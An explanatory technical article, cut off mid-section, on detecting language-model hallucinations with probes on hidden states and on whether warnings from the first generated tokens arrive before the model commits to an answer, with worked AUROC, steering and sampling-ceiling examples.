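# Detecting hallucinations from the first generated tokens, and why the warning can come too late to change the answer

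## How a probe reads a model while it writes, and what commitment means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent output that is false or that a supplied source text does not support. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a summary that correctly calls the Nubian goat a British breed, although the passage being summarised does not say so.

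One way to detect hallucinations is with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it writes and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The model computes some of these numbers before the answer begins and more with every word, so a probe can in principle give a warning before the answer is finished. Whether that warning leaves time to change the answer is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires knowing what happens inside the model between one word and the next.

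### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, write the update as

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

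where x(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is information that the attention mechanism brings in from the surrounding text, and m(ℓ) is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on that one token's vector. The vector x(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model that appears in one of the main experiments, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each hidden state. A single token therefore leaves 43,008 numbers for a probe to choose from.

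The next token depends directly on just one of these vectors, the top-layer hidden state h of the last token so far. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, give the standard formula:

P(next token) = softmax(W h + b)

The matrix W and the vector b turn h into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores.

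A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Suppose two city names are each a single token, and a model gives Yangon a probability of 60% and Naypyidaw 40%. Greedy decoding writes Yangon in every run. Sampling writes Naypyidaw in 40% of runs at temperature 1 and in about 36% at temperature 0.7.

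The main experiments use different decoding methods. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which studies seven models, uses greedy decoding. So does *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), which examines the step at which a model emits its answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) samples the same prompt many times at temperature 0.7. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) samples at temperature 0.6. It studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, and it scores the output for safety rather than truth.

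Once a token is chosen, it becomes part of the input to the model's later passes, as Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) note in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. One of Akarlar's prompts was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". In some runs the model continued with Naypyidaw, which is correct, and in others with Yangon, which is wrong. After Yangon, it went on to describe the largest city in Myanmar, which was a sensible continuation because the text now included the mistake. Ordinary decoding never deletes a token, so the model can correct itself only by writing more.

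In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who has kept the prompt and the finished response can therefore recover the hidden states by running the text through the model again. This procedure, called forced decoding or teacher forcing, lets researchers train probes on stored answers.

### What a probe computes

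The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant (unrelated to the b in the softmax formula) and σ is the logistic function. For example, suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.5, −1) and the constant is −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, adding the constant gives 0.4, and applying the logistic function gives 0.60. The probe's estimate is therefore a 60% chance that the answer is a hallucination.

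The weights come from labelled examples. Roy and colleagues ask each model 500 trivia questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the weights by logistic regression. Their largest models have hidden states of about 4,000 numbers. With that many weights and only 500 questions, a probe could memorise the labels, so they compress the hidden states first. They then train on four fifths of the questions and test on the rest, rotating until every question has been in the test set.

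Hallucination probes learn from different kinds of labels. CH-Wang and colleagues label individual tokens as inside or outside a hallucinated phrase. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train their probe without correctness labels. They sample ten answers to each question, measure how much the answers vary in meaning, and train the probe to predict whether that variation is high or low. Such a probe detects uncertainty, so it can miss an error that the model repeats in every sample.

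An accurate probe shows only that hidden states differ between good and bad answers. Its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states along which the two groups separate. Fitting the probe doesn't test whether the model's later layers use that direction.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a probe scores six answers. The three hallucinated ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three correct ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The answers at 0.9 and 0.7 each beat all three correct answers, which makes six wins. The one at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6, which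 makes eight. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

The AUROC calculation doesn't use an alarm threshold, but using the probe in practice requires one. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe catches two of the three hallucinations and wrongly flags one correct answer. At 0.35, it catches all three and still wrongly flags only one correct answer. The AUROC also doesn't account for when the warning comes. A detector that separated the two groups perfectly, but only after the last word, would score 1.0 even though its warning came too late to change the answer.

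### Changing a hidden state

Reading a hidden state leaves the answer alone. To find out what a state causes, researchers alter it and let the model carry on.

Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to a hidden state h during generation, giving h + αv. Roy and colleagues set v to the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of answers, and add it once, at one layer, at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues learn their vector from pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and use a separate on-off gate to select which requests receive the edit.

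Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. Akarlar takes two runs of the same prompt, one correct and one hallucinated, copies the state from one into the other at a single layer and step, and lets generation continue. If the answer flips more often than it does after control patches from unrelated runs, the copied state contains something that helps cause the answer.

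An intervention's leverage at a given position is how much it changes the final output. The intervention can change the next token, which then influences every later token, or it can leave the next token unchanged but alter hidden states that later tokens draw on through attention. Leverage and readout quality, which is how well a probe separates the two groups, need separate measurements.

### Two meanings of "trajectory", and one numbering of positions

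Papers in this area use "trajectory" in two senses, and Cherukuri and Varshney discuss both. A single token's trajectory runs through the layers, from its initial vector at the bottom of the network to its final hidden state at the top. A whole answer's trajectory is the sequence of final hidden states, one after each token. The *ICR Probe* detector follows each token through the layers. It measures how attention and the feed-forward network contribute to each layer's update, averages over the tokens, and classifies the resulting profile.

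How late a warning comes depends on how many tokens the model has already generated. The model runs all its layers for one token before the next token appears, so a probe can compare layer 5 with layer 25 at that token without waiting for more of the answer. From here on, "trajectory" means the path across generated tokens, and a trajectory probe reads hidden states at one or more generated positions, or the change between them.

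The papers number these positions differently, and the differences occur where the argument is most sensitive to them, so this report uses one numbering throughout. Position t is the hidden state after the model has read t of its own generated tokens, and it produces the distribution for token t + 1. Position 0 is therefore the end of the prompt, before the model has generated any output, and a probe there is called a prompt-end probe.

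| Source | Label in the paper | Position | Output already written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | position t | t | t tokens |
| Akarlar | step t | t | t tokens |
| Yeom and colleagues | t = 1 | 0 | none |
| Kossen and colleagues | token before generating | 0 | none |
| Kossen and colleagues | second last token | n, for an answer of n tokens | the whole answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, *REACT* | t0 | 1 | one reasoning token |
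| Zhang and colleagues, *REACT* | t2 | 3 | three reasoning tokens |

*REACT* starts counting positions at the marker that opens the model's written reasoning, so its positions don't indicate how far away the final answer is. The models it studies usually begin with "Okay, so I". The state labeled t2 is the one after the model has processed "Okay", the comma and "so", and the model uses it to produce the token "I".

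Results about "the first token" can thus describe the model just before a choice or just after it. Yeom and colleagues analyse the probabilities for the first token, which the model produces at position 0, when Yangon and Naypyidaw are both still possible. Akarlar's step 1 is the hidden state at position 1, after the model has taken the first token as input. If that token began the word Yangon, the hidden state depends on it, and a probe may do well at position 1 simply because it can detect the name.

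How much a probe can predict from position 0 depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the entire answer, so a good enough predictor could in principle work out every word from the prompt. Under sampling, all runs of a prompt share the same hidden state at position 0, so a probe can't tell from it which runs will hallucinate and can at best estimate how often they will. Akarlar therefore trains a prompt-end probe to predict each prompt's hallucination rate rather than whether a single answer will contain a hallucination.

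### Three ways to measure commitment

Commitment is the point after which a model rarely changes the answer it has begun. The experiments use three different measurements as proxies for this point, which nobody observes directly.

Akarlar compares output distributions. For a prompt that yields both correct and hallucinated answers, take six runs of each kind and average the next-token probabilities within each group at every step. Call the averages P for the hallucinated runs and Q for the correct ones. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

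D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If one group gives two tokens 75% and 25%, and the other gives them 25% and 75%, the divergence is 0.55. Akarlar dates the split to the first step at which the value exceeds 0.5. This catches the moment when the runs begin to differ, but differing is not the same as being unable to return. Two runs that open with "It" and "The" may have quite different next-token distributions and still end on the same city.

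Yeom and colleagues define the commitment step as the generation step at which the model emits its answer. If the response to a question about France is the single word "Paris", that is step 1. If the response is "The capital of France is Paris", and each word is one token, it is step 6, and the model's output at position 5 selects it. Because the measure depends on the content of the answer, it can skip preliminary wording. It works less well for answers of several tokens. In an example from their paper, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, so the token "Adam" starts the answer without settling it. A model may also name a city and then retract it in the next sentence.

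The remaining measurement identifies when interventions stop working. The experimenter repeats an edit at successive positions, lets the model write freely after each one, and records how often the outcome changes. Akarlar does this with patches, and Zhang and colleagues with steering vectors. Of the three measurements, this one comes closest to what commitment is supposed to mean, because it tests whether the answer can still be changed. However, it tests only one kind of edit. If an edit fails at position 4, the answer may already have been fixed, or the edit may have been a bad one. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by applying the same vector at the same strength at each position, so that a difference in effect cannot come from a difference in the vector.

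The three measurements can place commitment at three different tokens for the same answer. Output distributions may split over phrasing before any answer has appeared. Interventions may stop changing the answer before the model writes the answer-selecting token, if it would name the same city whichever continuation it wrote. They may also still work after that token, if a later push can make the model retract its answer. A claim that a model "has committed" by some token is therefore incomplete without the measurement used.

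### The timing argument

With these terms the case for late warnings comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Readings of the hidden states improve after the model has generated some tokens.
2. By that time the answer is settled.
3. Interventions after that time fail to change it.

So readings that are good enough to act on come too late for control.

Testing the opening premise requires comparing probes at position 0 and at later positions, in the same model and on the same questions. If a prompt-end probe does just as well, there is no reason to wait, and the argument has no basis. If later probes do better, the reason matters. Once the model has generated "Yangon", its hidden state contains evidence about the error that did not exist one token earlier, but generating that token also selected the answer. In that case the warning arrives at the same time as the commitment, and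 a better classifier would not separate them. But probe performance could also improve for other reasons, some tokens before the choice, leaving time to act.

The claim that the answer is settled is hard to establish because commitment is hard to measure. The claim also depends on how token positions are numbered. An error of one position can make a warning that comes before the choice appear to come after it.

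Steering can fail for reasons other than being applied too late. Roy and colleagues name two: the probe may have found a feature that accompanies hallucination without producing it, or the edit may have had the wrong size or been applied in too few places. Comparing results at different token positions helps to separate these causes from lateness. If a vector fails even at position 0, before the model has written anything, generated tokens can't have already determined the answer. A vector that works early but fails later at the same strength is much better evidence that the later edit came too late.

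Different experiments test each premise. Detectors applied to the first few generated tokens test whether waiting makes detection more accurate. Sampling one prompt repeatedly and searching for the token that selects the answer give evidence about when the model commits to an answer. Patching and steering at successive positions show whether interventions have less effect on the answer as the text grows.

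## What probes over the first generated tokens detect

A detector that runs after the model has generated part of the answer has more hidden states available than one that runs at the end of the prompt. Whether this improves detection depends on which hidden states the detector uses and how it combines them.

### Building a trajectory probe

The simplest design applies the linear probe to a single position t, reading the hidden state h(t) in a chosen layer:

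p(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses a baseline of this form, without the constant b, both before the answer begins and at the second-last token, once the model has processed the whole answer. A researcher could instead choose t = 1 or t = 3.

A difference probe reads the change between the end of the prompt and the first generated position:

d = h(1) − h(0), p = σ(w · d + b)

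Subtracting h(0) removes whatever the two states share, such as the topic of the question. It doesn't help compare sampled answers to a single prompt, because those runs all have the same h(0). Subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount before the logistic function, so the ranking doesn't change. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), an evaluation of 22 detection methods, includes a version that takes the states just before and just after the answer token. This version gives the classifier the difference between the two states, the length of that difference and the cosine of the angle between the states.

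A running mean averages all the generated positions so far:

m(t) = (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(t)) / t

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, apply a probe to this average after every token. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, prefer a running maximum. They pass each hidden state through a small neural network to get a vector z(i), and then keep the largest value that each entry k has reached:

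M(t, k) = max of z(i, k) over all i ≤ t

Suppose one number in the state is 0.2 at the end of the prompt and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 at the next three positions. At position 3, a single-position probe reads 0.1, the running mean is 0.43 and the running maximum is 0.9. The first-token difference is 0.7.

The last design adds a second classifier. The first probe produces a score at every position, and the second classifier, g, takes features of the whole sequence of scores:

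q = g(f₁(P), f₂(P), …, fₖ(P)), with P = (p(1), p(2), …, p(N))

Chrabąszcz and colleagues use features of the score such as its mean, variance, slope and how often it crosses its average. They also include scores from the prompt, so their trajectory starts before the model generates its first token.

A running mean or maximum at position t uses only tokens up to t, but some sequence classifiers also use later ones. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, train several networks to label every token as safe, as the start of a hallucination or as its continuation. Most of these networks process the sequence in both directions, so they can mark where an error began only once the text after it exists. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show how accurate a warning would be during generation.

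### Comparing positions

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, compared linear probes at the end of the prompt with probes at the end of the answer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about a supplied passage, using greedy decoding. An answer counted as hallucinated if its word-overlap score (F1) against the reference answer was below 0.5. Singh trained a separate probe at each layer and position and reported the best layer for each position.

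Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, compare probing at the last generated token with probing at the last token of the answer's first sentence, averaging over five question-answering datasets. Their probe is a small neural network, and they use a judge model to grade answers that don't exactly match the reference.

| Source | Model | Earlier reading | AUROC | Later reading | AUROC |
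|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, English | Llama 3.1 8B | prompt end | 0.769 | answer end | 0.811 |
| Singh, English | Mistral 7B | prompt end | 0.755 | answer end | 0.894 |
| Singh, English | Qwen2.5 7B | prompt end | 0.771 | answer end | 0.837 |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | end of first sentence | 0.875 | last token | 0.725 |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | end of first sentence | 0.869 | last token | 0.853 |

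In Singh's English data, the answer-end probe outperforms the prompt-end probe in all three models, by 0.04 to 0.14 AUROC. But the prompt-end probe achieves 65% to 86% of the answer-end probe's improvement over chance. Singh also tested Hindi and a mixture of Hindi and English, where AUROC reached 0.99. Those figures are less reliable because the models gave so few correct answers. Mistral, for example, answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly.

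Wang, Cao and colleagues found that a later reading can also be worse. Llama often kept writing until it hit the 30-token limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it answered with the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself. In another case it contradicted its first answer. The final hidden state therefore came from text that had little to do with the answer. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were nearly the same and the choice between them mattered little. Cutting off the extra text also helped predictive entropy, an uncertainty score computed from output probabilities rather than hidden states, raising its AUROC from 0.582 to 0.764 on Llama.

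Orgad and colleagues had found that truthfulness is best read from the token that states the answer, but locating that token requires the reference answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues used the end of the first sentence as a stand-in. If the signal peaks there, it peaks just after the answer appears. Neither comparison in the table tests whether it peaks there, because neither measures the signal at each opening token. Roy and colleagues do this in seven models.

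### Comparing ways to pool

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a much larger effect from pooling, which combines many positions into one vector. They studied seven reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer, and predicted whether the final response would be harmful. Over 28 combinations of model and training data, a probe at the last token averaged an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for average pooling and 0.925 for max pooling. The single-token score was also unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

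Part of that gap comes from the training data. The researchers trained most of the probes on template prompts or messages from existing datasets, then applied them to reasoning the models had written. Training the probes on the models' own reasoning raised the last-token average to about 0.86, compared with 0.96 for max pooling. The pooled vectors also cover the prompt, so probes can detect a harmful request directly, whereas a factual question seldom indicates that the model will answer it incorrectly.

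The same paper also tests a task closer to hallucination, predicting errors in mathematics. Max-pooled probes did worse on this task, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on the MATH dataset and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A second classifier, trained and tested on the same dataset, scored 20 points higher on GSM8K and 6 points higher on MATH (a point is 0.01 of AUROC). Moving this classifier from MATH to GSM8K lowered its AUROC by 18.7 points. The classifier came close to its best performance after only 5% of the reasoning. That would leave plenty of time to act on a warning, although a classifier that also reads the prompt may just be recognising hard problems.

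Averaging over tokens also helped in an experiment that didn't measure truth. Wang, Isola and Cheung gave Qwen3-14B captions of images and asked it to imagine the scenes. They then tested whether two captions had similar hidden states when an image model represented the corresponding pictures similarly. On this measure, called kernel alignment, the average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over prompt tokens. No single generated token scored as high as the generated average, which suggests that different generated tokens carry complementary information about a subject. But a vector that represents the subject better might be no better at separating true statements from false ones.

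### A first-token difference probe on Llama 3.1 8B

An independent researcher has self-published a test of the difference probe described above, using layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and 2,559 answers to short factual questions from four datasets. The researcher fitted a strongly regularised logistic regression and projected each difference vector onto the resulting direction. The projection was positive for 96.8% of the wrong answers and negative for 91.9% of the correct ones. The AUROC was 0.95, and it stayed above 0.89 when the probe was trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. The signal was strongest at the first answer token and weaker at the next two.

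A probe that used only the prompt scored 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. The researcher concluded that the model hadn't committed to an answer while processing the prompt. The researcher then added the truth direction to the model's middle layers, which corrected no wrong answers. Subtracting it didn't make any correct answers wrong.

Taken at face value, these results fit the timing argument. The probe could read nothing before the answer, gave an excellent reading one token into it, and gave no control over the answer. But the evidence is weak. It comes from one author and one model, and the grading relied mainly on the first three tokens of each answer. A check on 1,800 answers extended to 15 tokens gave a similar separation, but only after the researcher dropped the answers on which the two gradings disagreed. The study also excluded every answer that opened with filler such as "The"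 or "Well". Such openings are common in ordinary use, where the start of the answer isn't known in advance.

The two AUROCs also come from different designs. The prompt-only test used features from all layers, while the successful probe used a single layer. Singh got 0.769 from the end of the prompt in the same model family, on a different task. The prompt-only score of 0.462 may therefore reflect a failed probe rather than an uninformative prompt. The steering result doesn't settle the timing question either, since the researcher reported no comparison of early and late edits.

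Removing the filler openings also guarantees that position 1 comes just after the model has written the first token of its answer. The high score at that position might reflect the model's knowledge or the token it has just written.

### What a later state can add

The most obvious addition is the emitted token, which anyone reading the text can also see. The word alone isn't always enough to identify an error, because "Yangon", the wrong answer in the Myanmar example, is the right answer to other questions. It can still help if wrong answers tend to be, for example, more famous names or rounder numbers. The word and the question together can be enough to determine whether the answer is correct.

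After the model generates the name, its layers process it alongside the question, and later states may also encode a mismatch between this combination and what the model learned in training. That signal would be absent at the end of the prompt, and a reader would need similar knowledge to detect the mismatch from the text.

Finally, each token gives the model another pass through its layers and a longer context to draw on. Wang, Isola and Cheung inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of Qwen3-14B's response. Alignment with the images rose sharply, although the phrase contains nothing about the scene and the model hadn't begun its description. A probe's reading could improve for this reason before the model names an answer.

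These explanations predict different results under suitable controls:

- A classifier that receives only the question and the emitted text measures how much the text gives away. Only the part of a probe's accuracy beyond that level needs the generator's hidden states.
- Comparing correct and wrong answers that begin with the same token removes token identity. Adam Smith and Adam Levine both begin with "Adam", so a probe that separates them after that token must be using something else.
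- Having a second model read the finished text shows whether the signal depends on the model that wrote it.
- Neutral filler placed before the answer tests whether extra computation alone improves the reading.

Wang, Isola and Cheung ran a version of the second-model test. As Qwen3-14B repeated the prompt, recalled facts and described the scene, its alignment curve on its own text showed distinct phases. Those phases disappeared when a different model, OLMo3-7B-Think, read the same text. The writing model's hidden states therefore contain something specific to that model.

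OLMo3 wrongly placed an Irish power station in Canada. As Qwen read OLMo's descriptions, Qwen's alignment improved at first and then declined, which Wang, Isola and Cheung tentatively attribute to content that conflicted with what Qwen represents. OLMo's alignment on its own descriptions kept improving with more tokens. This makes it harder to argue that a model reacts to its own mistakes, since it may react to another model's false statement and still treat its own as consistent.

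### How much the text gives away

Several high AUROCs in this literature come from benchmarks in which an answer's wording reveals a lot about whether it is hallucinated. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes in three models on the question-answering part of HaluEval. That benchmark contains ready-made pairs of answers, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.98 on HaluEval without using model internals, with a score based on word overlap between the hallucinated and reference answers.

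Their control uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice, so it doesn't prove that the hallucinated answer looks suspicious by itself. But it does show that a score near 1.0 on this benchmark doesn't have to come from a model's awareness of an error. They also reject their own before-and-after probe on such data because the prompt contains the answer text, so the model has already processed it by the "before" state.

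Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the word-overlap score performed at chance on HaluBench, where the best two hidden-state probes still reached 0.91 in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes therefore detect more than crude differences in wording. But both probes read the completed answer, so the result doesn't show that the signal is present at the first token.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use a much stronger reader of text. They give a source passage, a question and a finished response to a separate "observer" model, average the observer's hidden states over the response, and train a linear probe on the average. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six models in which human annotators marked the statements that the source doesn't support. Four different observers reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. None had access to the hidden states of the model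 that wrote the response. (Hussain and Kantarcioglu found every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but they used 500 responses in total, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090.)

The observer's own hidden states matter here. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the four observers whether the response contained unsupported content, the AUROC of their replies was between 0.418 and 0.728. So a language model with access only to the text can still represent a mismatch that word counts would miss. The source passage makes this easier, because for a trivia question without a passage, the observer would need to know the answer.

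Gupta and Buscaldi looked for the exact token at which a hallucination starts. An outside model located it at least as well as the generator did, in some cases even when the outside model was smaller. The task remains hard. In SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, starting tokens made up about 2.4% of the test text. A network that read each token's states separately had an AUROC of 0.900 for these tokens, but it found only 39% of them, and only 32% of the tokens it flagged were real starts. How soon such a detector can raise a usable alarm has to be measured separately.

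*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), also on RAGTruth, favours information from outside the model even more strongly. On responses by Mistral 7B, linear probes of its hidden states scored 0.543 to 0.574, and a network that followed the sequence of states scored 0.631 to 0.637. Features that didn't use hidden states scored 0.770 to 0.833, and adding the hidden states to them lowered the score.

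A probe's high score after the answer token is poor evidence that the generator's internal states held an earlier signal that was absent from the text. The probe may be relying on the emitted words, although matching a text-only detector's AUROC doesn't prove this, since two detectors can reach the same AUROC from different evidence. To support the claim of an earlier internal signal, a probe has to outperform a good text-only detector on the same answers or do well before the answer token appears.

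### Why averages can mislead

Pooling activations across tokens can make a probe sensitive to the emitted text, even when the researcher wants to study the model's computation. Goel and colleagues gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then used probes to tell these corrupted contexts from clean ones. At layer 0, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.500, while a probe on the average over all tokens reached about 0.91.

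Layer 0 is the embedding layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but hasn't yet related the tokens to one another, so it can't have detected an error. Goel and colleagues explain that averaging spreads the corruption over later positions. One of their problems contains 3 + 3 where 3 × 3 should be, and the vectors for the wrong symbols stay in the average at every later position. At layer 0, the pooled probe is therefore effectively classifying the words and numbers in the text.

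In a running mean, the token at position s has a weight of 1/t in the average at every position t from s onwards. If the error is the third token, it supplies a third of the average at position 3 and a tenth at position 10, so the probe can keep scoring high at position 10 even if the hidden state there contains nothing about the error. An error that first appears at position 100 supplies only a hundredth of the average, and may take several more tokens to push the score over a threshold. A running maximum avoids this dilution but also retains old evidence, because its entries never fall.

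One easy check is to fit the same pooled probe at layer 0, which shows how much of the score is available before any computation. Another is to probe only the last token. The corruption signal passed this second check in these experiments, where last-token probes in deeper layers detected the corruption with scores of 0.985 to 0.994. The models had evidently computed something about the wrong number by then. But on the corrupted problems, the same probes were close to guessing, at 0.47 to 0.53, when predicting whether the corruption would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one.

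## Sampling one prompt until its answers split

When a model answers one question correctly and another wrongly, the questions differ in topic, wording and difficulty, and a probe can detect any of those. Comparing several answers to the same question removes these differences. Akarlar ran each prompt through Qwen2.5-1.5B many times at temperature 0.7 and looked for prompts that produced both correct and false answers.

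### Twenty answers to each of 61 prompts

Akarlar wrote 61 prompts of six kinds. In the largest group, the model has to continue a sentence about something invented, such as "The Edict of Valstrom, proclaimed in 1534, declared that". Prompts in the other groups contain a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), require a fact, arithmetic, or two steps of reasoning, or repeat a common misconception.

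The model answered each prompt 20 times. Akarlar sorted the answers by searching them for phrases from two lists, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Answers that matched neither list went into a third group, "other", which held more than a fifth of the total. A prompt "bifurcates", or splits, if at least two of its answers are correct and at least two are hallucinated.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Prompts that split | Average hallucination rate |
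|---|---|---|---|
| Invented subject | 22 | 8 | 89% |
| False premise | 14 | 12 | 50% |
| Fact | 14 | 4 | 23% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 9% |
| Multi-step | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Misconception | 3 | 1 | 12% |

Twenty-seven prompts split. Akarlar's summary lists 13 false-premise prompts among them, but the counts for individual prompts give 12, which is also the number needed to reach 27. The Myanmar prompt is one of the 27, with 3 correct answers and 17 hallucinated ones. The Edict of Valstrom prompt narrowly misses being counted as split, because the model invented details of the edict in 19 runs and answered correctly in only one.

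### Identical at position 0, different at position 1

Two runs that will produce different answers, Yangon and Naypyidaw, have the same hidden states at position 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions there is therefore zero by construction, and Akarlar uses this zero to check the software.

Sampling then picks a different token in each run, so the model's input differs between the two runs at position 1. The divergence at that position ranges from 0.12 to 19.25. It first exceeds Akarlar's threshold of 0.5 at position 1 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, and at position 2 in the other two, both arithmetic problems. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a hallucination at its first generated token.

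Much of this jump would occur even if all the answers were correct, because correct answers that open with different words also diverge. Comparing one set of correct runs with another would show how much of the divergence comes from wording alone, but Akarlar doesn't report that comparison.

One correct run on the Amazon prompt begins "it is called the Amazon River" and only later states that the river isn't in Europe. One hallucinated run begins "it has a significant impact". Both start with "it", so their hidden states are still identical at position 1, and the words "it is called" don't reject the false premise either. The token that makes the answer true or false comes later, and finding it requires tracking the answer's content.

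### A ceiling on probes that read only the prompt

Any prompt-end probe gives all 20 Myanmar answers the same score because they share the same state at position 0, so its AUROC within that prompt is exactly 0.5. It can still do well across a set of prompts if some produce hallucinations more often than others.

The best possible probe would output each prompt's true hallucination rate. Suppose half the prompts have a rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.9, and the model answers each prompt equally often. If we draw one hallucinated answer and one correct answer at random, the hallucinated one comes from a 0.9 prompt with probability 0.9, and the correct one comes from a 0.1 prompt with probability 0.9. The hallucinated answer therefore gets the higher score in 81% of pairs. In 18%, both answers come from prompts with the same rate, which is a tie and counts half. In the remaining 1%, the correct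 answer scores higher. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

With rates of 0.3 and 0.7 the same steps give 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If every prompt has a rate of 0.5, all pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.50, although the probe knows every rate exactly. In general the ceiling is

AUROC = 1/2 + E|r − r′| / (4m(1 − m))

where r and r′ are the rates of two prompts drawn at random, E|r − r′| is the average gap between them, and m is the average rate. A better classifier can't exceed this value, because position 0 contains nothing about how the random draws will turn out.

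The same ceiling applies in medical statistics. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a normal distribution, 0.83 when they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.93 when most of them lay near 0 or 1. The formula also gives 0.83 for evenly spread risks.

Based on Akarlar's counts, the ceiling is about 0.93 over all 61 prompts and about 0.75 over the 27 that split. Both figures are slightly too high because they leave out the "other" answers and treat the observed rates as the true ones. The difference comes from prompts like the Edict of Valstrom, where a warning given before the model writes anything is right 19 times out of 20. The same warning on the Myanmar prompt would be right 17 times, but it would also flag the three correct answers.

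For this reason, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, recommend reporting separately how well a method tells easy questions from hard ones and how well it tells correct from incorrect answers to a single question. They tested scores based on next-token probabilities in five reasoning models. Every score worked better across questions than within them, and in one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question result was close to chance. Information about the question's difficulty was available early in the response, while the weaker information about the particular answer came mostly near the end.

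Greedy decoding has no such ceiling, because the prompt fixes the answer, so every rate is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an AUROC of 1.0. Real probes fall well short of that. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained prompt-end probes to predict success on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for the majority answer among five samples, a difference they attributed to less noise in the greedy labels. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the order was reversed, with 0.68 for greedy answers and 0.85 for majority answers. Greedy decoding removes the limit set by chance, but the probe still has to predict the result of a computation the model hasn't yet carried out.

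Under sampling, a later probe can beat a prompt-end probe simply because its input reflects which answer was sampled. Singh's probes also improved by the end of the answer, but Singh used greedy decoding, so sampling can't explain that gain.

### What the prompt-end probe learned

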